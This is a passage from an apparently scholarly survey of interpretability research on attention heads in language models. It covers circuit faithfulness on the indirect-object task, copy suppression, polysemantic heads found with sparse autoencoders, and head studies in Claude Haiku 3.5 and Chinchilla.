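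The 100% overlap depends on how one counts nodes, however. Wang and colleagues defined a node as a head at a particular position. By that definition, the duplicate-token and previous-token heads in the new connections are new nodes, because they are used at positions tied to "Mary".

The claim that the heads kept their functions is also questionable. Nainani and colleagues compared each head's attention on the original prompts and on the variants. When they ran the circuit alone, most heads' attention changed by less than 0.05, but running the circuit alone is also what produces S2 hacking. In the full model, attention changed more for several heads, including the name movers.

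The DoubleIO circuit can't be using the algorithm that Wang and colleagues described, which removes every repeated name. In this circuit, both names trigger signals that work against them, yet the circuit still favors one. Which one it favors depends partly on the order of the names, which plays no part in the algorithm's three steps. Both the model and the new circuit did better when "Mary" came before "John", and previous-token head 2.2 attended mainly to whichever name came first.

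The two findings would be compatible if the heads only made each repeated name less likely, by an amount that depends on its position and other details, rather than removing it outright. When only one name is repeated, the result is the same as removing it. On that view, the circuit generalizes, but the three-step description only summarizes its behavior on prompts with one repeated name.

### Failures on ordinary prompts

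The circuit can also go wrong without any change to the pattern of names, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They looked for the prompts on which the circuit and the model disagreed most, rather than averaging over many prompts. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones containing three different names, for a total of a million pairs. For each pair they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, took all other activations from the corrupted one, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's.

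The average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. In the prompt with the largest divergence, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives someone a basketball. The model correctly predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them", and its third was "Daniel", a name that occurs only in the corrupted prompt.

This test is harsher than the one the circuit's discoverers used, because the corrupted prompt could mention a different place and object. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that this is fair, since the proposed algorithm uses only the names. When they repeated the test with matching places and objects, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the largest was still 8.83. If the model were certain of the right name, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of about 55%, and 8.83 would mean about 0.015%. Such extreme cases are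 rare, and 99% of the matched pairs stayed below 2.5. The prompts in the bad cases look ordinary. For example, after a sentence about Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house, the model predicted that "Jacob gave a necklace to" would continue with "Stephen", and the circuit predicted "Jacob".

In the same matched test, the largest divergence for the Greater-Than circuit, which completes years, was only 0.60, so not every circuit has poor worst cases.

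Many of the worst indirect-object prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. This was a guess, since they compared only eight objects and did not trace a mechanism. Later work showed that the object can matter.

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on about 0.9% of indirect-object prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit gets the same prompts wrong. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit's faithfulness was still 0.956, because the model's errors are too rare to affect the average much.

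Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing heads that would bring the errors back. They restored 63 combinations of head and position and tested the larger circuit on new prompts that included 225 errors. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind never reproduced more than 41.3%.

The added heads recovered 137 of the model's errors, and most of these depended on heads already in the circuit. Zhang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' altered signal from the larger circuit and fed it to the original circuit's name movers. The original circuit then chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Its name movers could produce the model's mistakes, but only when they received the altered signal.

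Part of the altered signal came from the object. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the prompt the same but replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they repeated the swap while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the suppression of the repeated name can depend on what John is giving away, although which property of the object matters is still unclear.

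### A separate circuit for every prompt

The circuits discussed so far summarize many prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces one circuit per prompt. Its method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), looks for the information that causes a head to attend from one token to another.

It starts from the head's QK circuit, the matrix $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

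$$W_Q W_K^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each piece has a strength $\sigma_k$ and two directions, called singular vectors. One of them, $u_k$, applies to the token that the head attends from, and the other, $v_k$, to the token it attends to. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual-stream vectors at two positions, the score for attending from $i$ to $j$, before scaling, is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)\,(x_j \cdot v_k).$$

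A piece adds a lot to the score if $x_i$ has a large component along $u_k$ and $x_j$ has a large one along the matching $v_k$. The stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so each piece can be divided further by which components contributed to it. Suppose $\sigma_k$ is 3, an earlier head wrote 2 units along $u_k$ at "to", and the vector at "Mary" has 0.5 along $v_k$. That head's output along $u_k$ then adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for attending to "Mary".

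One component's output along one direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ selects the signals that matter as follows:

1. Choose a head and two tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. List all the candidate signals at one end of this link.
3. Estimate how much each one contributes to the attention weight after softmax, using the averaged gradients that EAP-IG also relies on.
4. Remove the strongest candidates one by one until the attention weight drops below a threshold, and keep the removed ones as the signals that caused it. For the indirect-object prompts, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head could attend to.
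5. Repeat the process for the attention heads that sent those signals, and continue back through the model.

Most signals used a single direction, so they were far narrower than a head's full output. ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, which removes one of the analyst's choices that affected the earlier circuits. It still needs a threshold, which Franco and colleagues set by a rule of thumb. It also doesn't explain why an MLP block wrote a particular signal.

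Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to three models on 3,000 prompts, made from 15 wordings with the names in both orders. They traced the prompts that each model got right and grouped the circuits by their Jaccard overlap, counting two connections as the same only if they also used the same direction. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for prompts with the indirect object first and one for those with the subject first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped mostly by wording. For example, one typical prompt has two people "commuting to" a place and another has them "working at" it. The circuits for these prompts differed in their use of head 4.5, probably because the first wording contains an extra "to". In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, neither name order nor wording divided the circuits cleanly.

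They also tried to describe the signals in words. For each one, a language model read the 40 excerpts of ordinary text that activated the signal most strongly and wrote a short description. A judge, also a language model, then checked whether the description fitted 20 of those excerpts and 20 random ones. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strongly activating excerpts. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is lenient, since the judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% in the three models, and guessing would give 50%.

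### The same heads or the same mechanism

Two prompts whose circuits contain the same heads share a mechanism only if those heads also exchange the same kind of information and respond to it in the same way. Comparing heads alone can therefore hide differences between prompts. Franco and colleagues found that the groups of circuits became more distinct when they compared connections and directions instead of only heads and MLP blocks.

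Franco and colleagues' main example is name mover 9.9. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote the matching signal at "to", which led head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The signals that shaped its query in the two cases pointed in partly opposite directions. They conclude that the head does the same job through different mechanisms.

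But opposite signals could also belong to one mechanism. If the signal from the S-inhibition heads marks the position that the name movers should avoid, it has to change when the names swap places. In earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues, reversing the position information was enough to make the model favour the wrong name, which supports this reading. However, a single position signal wouldn't explain why the cues seem to be of a different kind when the right name comes first. The evidence for that difference comes from descriptions written by a language model, so the question remains open.

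A similar result holds across languages. Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced 800 prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but many of the signals between them were specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. The average distance between two languages' circuits also rose with the distance between their grammars (a correlation of 0.83), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

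Different heads can also carry the same information. In GPT-2 small, the signals reaching head 3.2 when the subject came first closely matched those reaching head 4.7 when the indirect object came first. A comparison of heads would show a difference, even though the two heads may be performing the same function.

Finding heads with a familiar attention pattern doesn't establish that a model uses the same mechanism. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested the indirect-object task in three language models with different architectures. In a Pythia model, ablating the heads with the attention pattern of name movers improved performance by 7 percentage points, while ablating the previous-token heads reduced it by 82. But in OLMo, another open model, ablating the heads with the name-mover pattern reduced performance by 17 points, while ablating the previous-token heads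 improved it by 6.

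## One job or several: heads in small models studied on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues labeled head 10.7 in GPT-2 small a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the right name on the indirect-object task. They based that label entirely on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Researchers have since studied this head and many others on ordinary text, and found that some have one broad job while others seem to have several.

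### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that head 10.7 has one main job across GPT-2 small's training text. They illustrate it with the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that already appears in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
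3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

They call this copy suppression. The head's behavior on the indirect-object task is a special case. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 lowers that name's score, even though copying is correct on this task.

McDougall and colleagues then ablated the head on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data, and sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head helped most. That 5% accounted for half of the head's total benefit, and 80% of the sample met all three of their criteria for copy suppression. The copied token had to be among the model's ten strongest predictions partway through, one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and one of the ten whose scores the head lowered most. They checked the first criterion with the logit lens, which applies the model's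 final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer.

The head's weights support the same conclusion. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues computed how the OV circuit would change all the scores if the head attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. They then paired every token the model could be predicting with every token the head could attend to. For 95.72% of predictions, the QK circuit matched the prediction most strongly with the same token in the text. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so this second result might only show that the head attends to tokens that resemble the current one. As a control, they put the current token in the query instead of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker.

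### Removing everything except copy suppression

These results show that the head can suppress copies, but not how much of its activity this accounts for. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything else the head does, using two restrictions:

- When the head copies information from a token, it keeps only the part that lowers that token's own score.
- It keeps the contributions of only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point. Averages replace the rest.

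After "All's fair in love and", the restricted head can still attend to "love" and lower its score, but it can do little else. The share of the head's effect that survives is

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where each $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. If ablating the head shifted the predictions by 0.10 and restricting it shifted them by 0.02, copy suppression would explain 80% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9%. It was higher, at 88.1%, for the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most.

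The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, though this is most of its effect on the model's loss (its prediction error). It also depends on attention weights that the hypothesis doesn't predict. The restricted head keeps its real weights on the tokens that remain, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a copy or how strongly. When they also restricted the queries to information about predicted tokens, they recovered less of the effect. The remaining 23% could come from other jobs or from details of copy suppression that their description leaves out.

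Copy suppression also connects findings that had seemed separate. Olsson and colleagues had described heads that do the opposite of induction. When a token repeats, these heads lower the score of the token that followed it last time. Head 10.7 scored highest in GPT-2 small both on this measure, using random repeated tokens, and on suppressing names in the indirect-object task, so the narrow label was accurate but too specific. Copy suppression explains some self-repair as well. When the name movers are removed, there is less copying to suppress, and the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation.

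### Head 1.4 and Python docstrings

A head in another small model did two jobs. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied how a model without MLP blocks predicts the names of a function's arguments in its docstring, the description that programmers write inside the function. Their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. In that circuit, head 1.4 behaved as an induction head in one part of the prompt and as a fuzzy previous-token head in another, where it spread its attention over the last few tokens.

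Follow-up work examined the head on 5,000 samples of the web text and code the model was trained on. This gave about 5 million rows of attention weights, each showing how the head divided its attention from one position. The researchers classified a row if a simple behaviour, or a mix of them, accounted for at least 95% of it. The most common pattern was attending to the previous few tokens. The next was inactivity, where the head attended to the markers at the start and end of a text. Rows that fitted none of the categories were third.

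When the current token was a new line with three or seven spaces of indentation, the researchers could not classify about 87% of the rows. Many of the seven-space rows still followed a consistent rule, in which the head attended from the new line to an earlier line with a larger indentation.

To test whether these behaviours mattered, the researchers wrote prompts that required each one, then switched the head off at the relevant position by making it attend only to the start-of-text marker.

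| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first: head on → off | Average probability of right token: head on → off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Switching the head off at other positions made little difference. All three behaviours can therefore affect the model's predictions, although prompts designed to bring out a behaviour don't show how often it matters in ordinary text. The researchers made little progress in working out how the head's weights produce the different patterns. A single, more complicated rule may still cover two or all three of them.

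### A survey of all 144 heads

Studying one head this closely takes a lot of work. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) instead used sparse autoencoders to quickly survey every head in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as "the current sentence is a question".

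They trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, placed end to end in one long vector. Each feature $\mathbf{d}_i$ therefore has 12 segments, one for each head, and the length of a segment shows roughly how strongly that head writes the feature. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

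If one head's segment has length 3, three others each have length 1, and the rest have length 0, the first head's share is 3/6, or 0.5.

For each head, an annotator examined the ten features with the largest shares, including the texts that activated them and the tokens whose scores they raised. In 14 heads, all ten features seemed closely related. In head 8.1, for example, they all copied prepositions from earlier in the text. Name mover 9.9 and previous-token head 4.11 were also among the 14, which suggests their labels from the indirect-object task describe much of what they do elsewhere. Since the other 130 heads had at least one feature that didn't fit, Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of the heads do two or more unrelated tasks.

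The autoencoder features for head 10.2 suggested that it copied digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completed web addresses. To check this without the autoencoder, the researchers wrote prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

### How the survey judged "unrelated"

Kissane and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound, because a head whose top ten features are related could still have other jobs that appear in lower-ranked features. But the estimate is a lower bound only if the annotator was right about which features were unrelated. Eight of the heads that failed had only one or two exceptions. If those exceptions were autoencoder errors, the share of heads with several jobs would fall from 90% to about 85%. An autoencoder can also split one broad job into many narrow features,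 which would make a head look more varied than it is.

The annotator also had to decide how broad a job could be. All ten features of head 5.10 raised the scores of tokens related to the topic of the text. Some of the topics were unrelated, so the annotator counted the head as having several jobs, though Kissane and colleagues note that it could equally be a general "context" head. All ten features of head 6.9 were about induction, and the annotator counted them as related even though induction features are usually specific to particular tokens. If the annotator had been as strict as with head 5.10, head 6.9 might have counted as having several jobs too. The survey provides good evidence that short task labels leave a lot out, but the 90% figure depends on judgments like these.

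Heads with the same label can also behave differently. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both count as induction heads, but the features of head 5.1 mostly activated when at least two tokens in a row matched, as in "A B C … A B", where the next token should be C. Kissane and colleagues tested this on random repeated tokens by measuring each head's average attention to the token that induction would predict. Head 5.1 averaged below 0.3 when one token matched but above 0.7 for longer matches, while head 5.5 reached 0.7 with a single match. When they replaced the first token of each longer match in real text with a random one, the average for head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

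This could explain why head 5.5 is part of the indirect-object circuit and head 5.1 isn't. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John", the two occurrences of "John" follow different tokens, so only one token matches.

The autoencoders also helped explain the "position information" in that circuit, which Wang and colleagues had left unresolved. The relevant features indicated whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and". To check this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text but kept the same order around "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference that would have been lost by setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", just 43% was preserved. The heads were therefore relying on a word that appeared in every template,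 which would be hard to notice using those templates alone.

### Does a narrow set of prompts help or mislead?

In an online forum debate among interpretability researchers on this question, one from Anthropic described an early attempt to study how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as input. Clear patterns appeared at once, but the explanation did not hold on the full range of training text, where the components often mainly did other things. The researcher worried more about reaching a false conclusion than about leaving something out.

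The same researcher compared two ways to describe competing proteins: a table of how strongly each protein binds to its target, and a list of which proteins block which others in practice. The list is simpler and works for familiar mixtures, but only the table lets you predict what happens in a new one. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will be safe in unfamiliar situations needs a description more like the table.

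The reply was that this criticism also applies to induction heads, which researchers had explained using text where induction occurs, although the same heads also do other things. Induction differs from the indirect-object task in degree, since it is useful on far more text. The critic answered that, in informal checks of many random examples, most induction heads seemed to do mainly induction. If a head has one dominant job, its other jobs should interfere only mildly with an analysis of that job.

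The critic also distinguished a head with several jobs from a head with one badly described job. For example, a neuron labeled a golden retriever detector might turn out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds. It would still have one job, but the label would be wrong. Head 10.7 fits this pattern of bad description well, since the behaviors behind its two earlier labels both turned out to be copy suppression. Head 10.2 doesn't, because it is hard to think of a natural description that covers both digits and web addresses. Head 1.4 could still be either kind.

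The two sides agreed on more than their opening positions suggest. The critic accepted that researchers can make a lot of progress with narrow prompts, and the other researcher conceded that the indirect-object task is far from central to what GPT-2 learned. Both saw some merit in training a small model on the narrow task alone, because no other circuits would be hidden in it. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) did this with a symbolic version of the task, and a one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly. But GPT-2 small's circuit is far larger, so the simple solution is weak evidence of how GPT-2 solves the task.

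A narrow set of prompts is still a sensible place to start if researchers then test the result on other text, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7.

### Starting without a task

Several projects in 2026 tried to describe heads without first choosing a task. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of each head's attention and had it write a short Python program to predict the pattern from the text alone. They scored each program by how much its predicted weights overlapped with the real ones. To calculate the overlap, they took the smaller of the predicted and real weights for every pair of tokens, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger weights. If a head puts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two tokens and the program predicts 0.5 for both, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

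The reported average overlap for the best program in GPT-2 small is 69% in one place and 61% in another. For 96% of GPT-2 small's heads, the best program was one the language model wrote for a different head. Many of the programs mainly attend to the first token, a common pattern in heads that contribute little.

Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with programs in place of real attention patterns, starting with the best matches. On question-answering tests, they could replace 30–40% of the heads without much loss. But in GPT-2, deleting the same heads worked almost as well until about half were gone, so the test is weak evidence that the programs captured what those heads do. The examples also came from simple stories, and the programs describe only where a head attends, not what it writes.

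Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compare each head with its own average behaviour. Using about 2 million tokens of web text, they measure $W_{st}$, the average attention that token $s$ gives token $t$ when both are present, and $\mu_t$, the average information that the head copies from $t$. In a new text where $s$ is the current token, the predicted output of the head is

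$$\hat{z} = \sum_t \hat{A}_{st}\,\mu_t, \qquad \hat{A}_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}},$$

where the sums run over the tokens in the text (with an adjustment for repeated tokens). Suppose "was" gives "October" an average weight of 0.3 and "the" an average of 0.1. If these were the only tokens the head could attend to, the prediction would be 0.75 for "October" and 0.25 for "the". The prediction takes no account of word order. The further the head's real output is from it, the more the head is responding to something specific to the text.

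Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by this difference, after averaging the real and predicted outputs for each current token. The top 20 included three induction heads, three name movers and two backup name movers, none of which they had searched for with special prompts. They also found heads that carry information about position, and one head, 9.8, that seems to carry the document's topic. When they showed the model passages of web text twice in a row, the difference grew most in head 5.1. This fits the finding that head 5.1 responds to longer matches, since a repeated passage contains many.

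However, the method ranked several previous-token and duplicate-token heads near the bottom, even though the circuits depend on such heads. A previous-token head's average output over many texts depends on which words usually come before which, and the averages in the prediction already contain this information. The ranking therefore splits the induction circuit, with induction heads near the top and the previous-token heads that supply them near the bottom. It also doesn't label the heads, so Adler and colleagues took many of their labels from the indirect-object circuit and based several new ones on a few striking examples.

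Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, start from the weights. Like Franco and colleagues, they split a head's QK circuit into pairs of directions, and they do the same for its OV circuit. They treat each head as a channel that passes information when the current token and an earlier one match a strong pair in the QK circuit and the earlier token also matches a strong direction in the OV circuit. A language model then describes the text that activates the strongest directions.

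Head 25 in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, was given labels about Christmas, seasonal events and Halloween, but also about phrases such as "from [place]". Cho and colleagues disrupted the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" by removing the pair of directions linked to festivals. An analyst who had studied only texts about holidays would probably have called it just a Halloween head.

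The number of labels is not a reliable count of a head's jobs. Cho and colleagues note that automatic descriptions can sound plausible even for random directions, and that many of the directions they tested scored zero. A direction can also mix several meanings or capture only part of one. This is likely because the method forces the directions on each side of a circuit to be at right angles to each other, whether or not the head's jobs divide up that way.

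## Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5: narrow tests against ordinary text

In 2025, Anthropic researchers labeled several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's commercial models, by what they did in particular tasks. One head measured the width of a line of text, and another picked the answer to a multiple-choice question. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these two heads on ordinary text and studied two others the same way.

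A label from a narrow test can mislead in three ways. The head may have other jobs that the test didn't cover, so switching it off would damage behavior unrelated to the label. Its one job may be broader than the label, so a researcher would look for its effects in too few places. Or the label may describe a rule that covers only some of the cases it is supposed to explain, and predictions based on it will fail even on the right kind of text.

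### Attributing attention to features

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head connects, but not which properties of those tokens it responds to. "Sally" is a name, a woman's name and possibly an aunt's name, and a head could be responding to any of these. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) distinguish these possibilities with a method they call QK attribution.

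The method relies on features, the learned directions that Kissane and colleagues also used in their survey of GPT-2 small. HeadVis takes its features from a dictionary of 10 million trained on Haiku. Each residual-stream vector is roughly a sum of the features active at that token. Suppose feature $i$ has direction $f_i$ and strength $a_i$ at the token the head attends from, and feature $j$ has direction $f_j$ and strength $b_j$ at the token it attends to. The attention score before softmax is then

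$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(f_i\,W_Q W_K^{\top} f_j^{\top}\big) + \text{remaining terms}.$$

Each term in the sum pairs a property of the current token with a property of the earlier one. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the remaining terms, most of which involve a bias, the part of the vector that stays the same whichever features are active. There is also an error term for whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

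Kamath and colleagues studied why Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads responsible attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was specifically the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This required altering 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that self-repair was hiding part of the effect.

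OV attribution does the same for a head's output. It pairs a feature at the attended token with a feature the head writes at the current token, which shows what the head does with the information it reads.

QK attribution explains the score a head gives a token, but the attention that token gets also depends on the scores of competing tokens. If a token has a score of 4 and its only competitor has a score of 0, the token gets 98% of the attention. If the competitor also has a score of 4, the first token gets 50%, although its attribution is the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of the other tokens by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

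### Looking for separate jobs

HeadVis also displays attention patterns from a large sample of text, sorted by how strongly the head attends, along with the tokens it attends from and to most. To check quickly whether a head has several jobs, HeadVis collects the pairs of tokens for which the head writes the largest outputs. It then plots their queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which these vectors vary most, which it finds with principal component analysis (PCA). Separate clusters in the plots suggest that the head has more than one job.

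Two clusters in a PCA plot may differ in a way that has no effect on the attention score, and two real jobs may overlap because they differ only in directions the plot leaves out. Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them.

### Fuzzy induction

Luger and colleagues looked for induction heads in Haiku using tokens that repeat in ordinary text. For each repeat, they measured how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the previous occurrence. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, but those in the middle layers also matched tokens that were only similar. The measure counts only exact repeats, so it misses these looser matches.

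One of these heads responded strongly to "gleam" in a poem. The word hadn't appeared before, so literal induction was impossible, but the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". QK attribution traced this to a match between a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, active at "gleam", and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Only the matching was fuzzy, because the OV circuit then worked as it does in literal induction, reading "line break" at the attended token and raising the score of a line break as the next token.

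Other heads matched words with their translations, with their opposites, or with related family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Some matched the first item of one list with the first item of another. The random repeated tokens that Olsson and colleagues used to identify induction heads contain no rhymes, translations or lists, so they could not reveal these matches. "Induction head" is still a good label for these heads if a match doesn't have to be an exact repeat.

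### The line-width head

The line-width head comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly. To do this, it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. The line-width head attends from each line break to the previous one and computes the width of the line between them, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before.

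Gurnee and colleagues had already noticed that on other text, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to "@@" instead. Records of changes to code use this string as a marker, and it may be a sensible place to restart a count. When "@@" was inserted into a prose prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it there too, and Haiku became worse at predicting the line break. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few disrupted the prediction severely, and most of those looked like code.

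Luger and colleagues found that the line-width head has three jobs:

- **Line breaks.** It attends from a line break to the previous one, as in the original study.
- **Split words.** The tokenizer divides "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".
- **Years.** The tokenizer divides 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

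The three jobs accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. In the PCA plots, the jobs formed separate clusters for queries, keys and outputs, and Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A skeptic could argue that years and split words are a single job, since in both cases the head connects pieces that the tokenizer has separated. The clusters are evidence against this, but they don't settle it, given the limits of PCA. A stronger test would be to build three smaller heads that each do one of the jobs and check whether together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this for this head.

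A correct description of a head's job can still be wrong about its range. The attributions for years paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit. An attribution explains the attention on one example, so finding a rule's range requires changing the example until the rule stops working.

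### The correct-letter heads in Chinchilla

The research behind the answer-selection head began with a different model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how it answers MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model has to identify the right option and also produce its letter. When they had to give the letter, versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the largest scored 68%. The paper investigated how the largest version gets from the right option to the right letter.

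They measured how much each component directly raised the score of the right letter. Out of more than 5,000 heads and 80 MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Some of these heads, the correct-letter heads, attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it. Earlier heads attend from the last token to the text of the right option, and their output changes the correct-letter heads' queries, which determines which letter those heads copy.

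To find out what the queries and keys represent, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average from each and compressed the rest from 128 numbers to three. The keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each right answer clustered in the same direction as its key. Attention computed from these compressed vectors worked as well as the original on ordinary MMLU questions. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three numbers represent "Nth item in a list". If B is right, the head would then attend to the second item and copy whatever label it has.

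This explanation predicts that the labels themselves shouldn't matter, so they changed the prompts to test it:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons between options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | Compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Digits 1 to 4 as labels | Chinchilla did the task poorly, and the heads didn't seem to contribute |

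In the random-letter test, the loss measures how little probability the model gives the right label. Recovering part of the loss means the three numbers still carry some information about position in a list, but part of what they represent is specific to A, B, C and D. With the new letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were closer to the average, so the match between them was weaker. One possible reason is that Chinchilla had seen far more lists labeled A to D than labeled with random letters. The digits failed differently. In informal checks, the information to be copied seemed intact, but the heads gave it almost no attention.

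Lieberum and colleagues also tried to write each head as a few lines of code with variables such as "item number" and "correct item number". They concluded that these variable names were only approximately right, because the heads, unlike the code, do not treat all labels alike. They expected the difference to matter for odd lists, such as one labeled 1, 2, C, D.

The letters A to D also have a special status in models other than Chinchilla. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave several open models questions whose options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. In an Olmo model and a Qwen model, the scores of A, B, C and D sometimes rose first, although none of them was an option, and the right labels overtook them only in late layers.

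The Chinchilla study used only multiple-choice questions as prompts. Lieberum and colleagues point out that choosing a letter might be one case of something more general that the same heads do on other text. The work on Haiku supports this possibility for a related head.

### The answer-selection head

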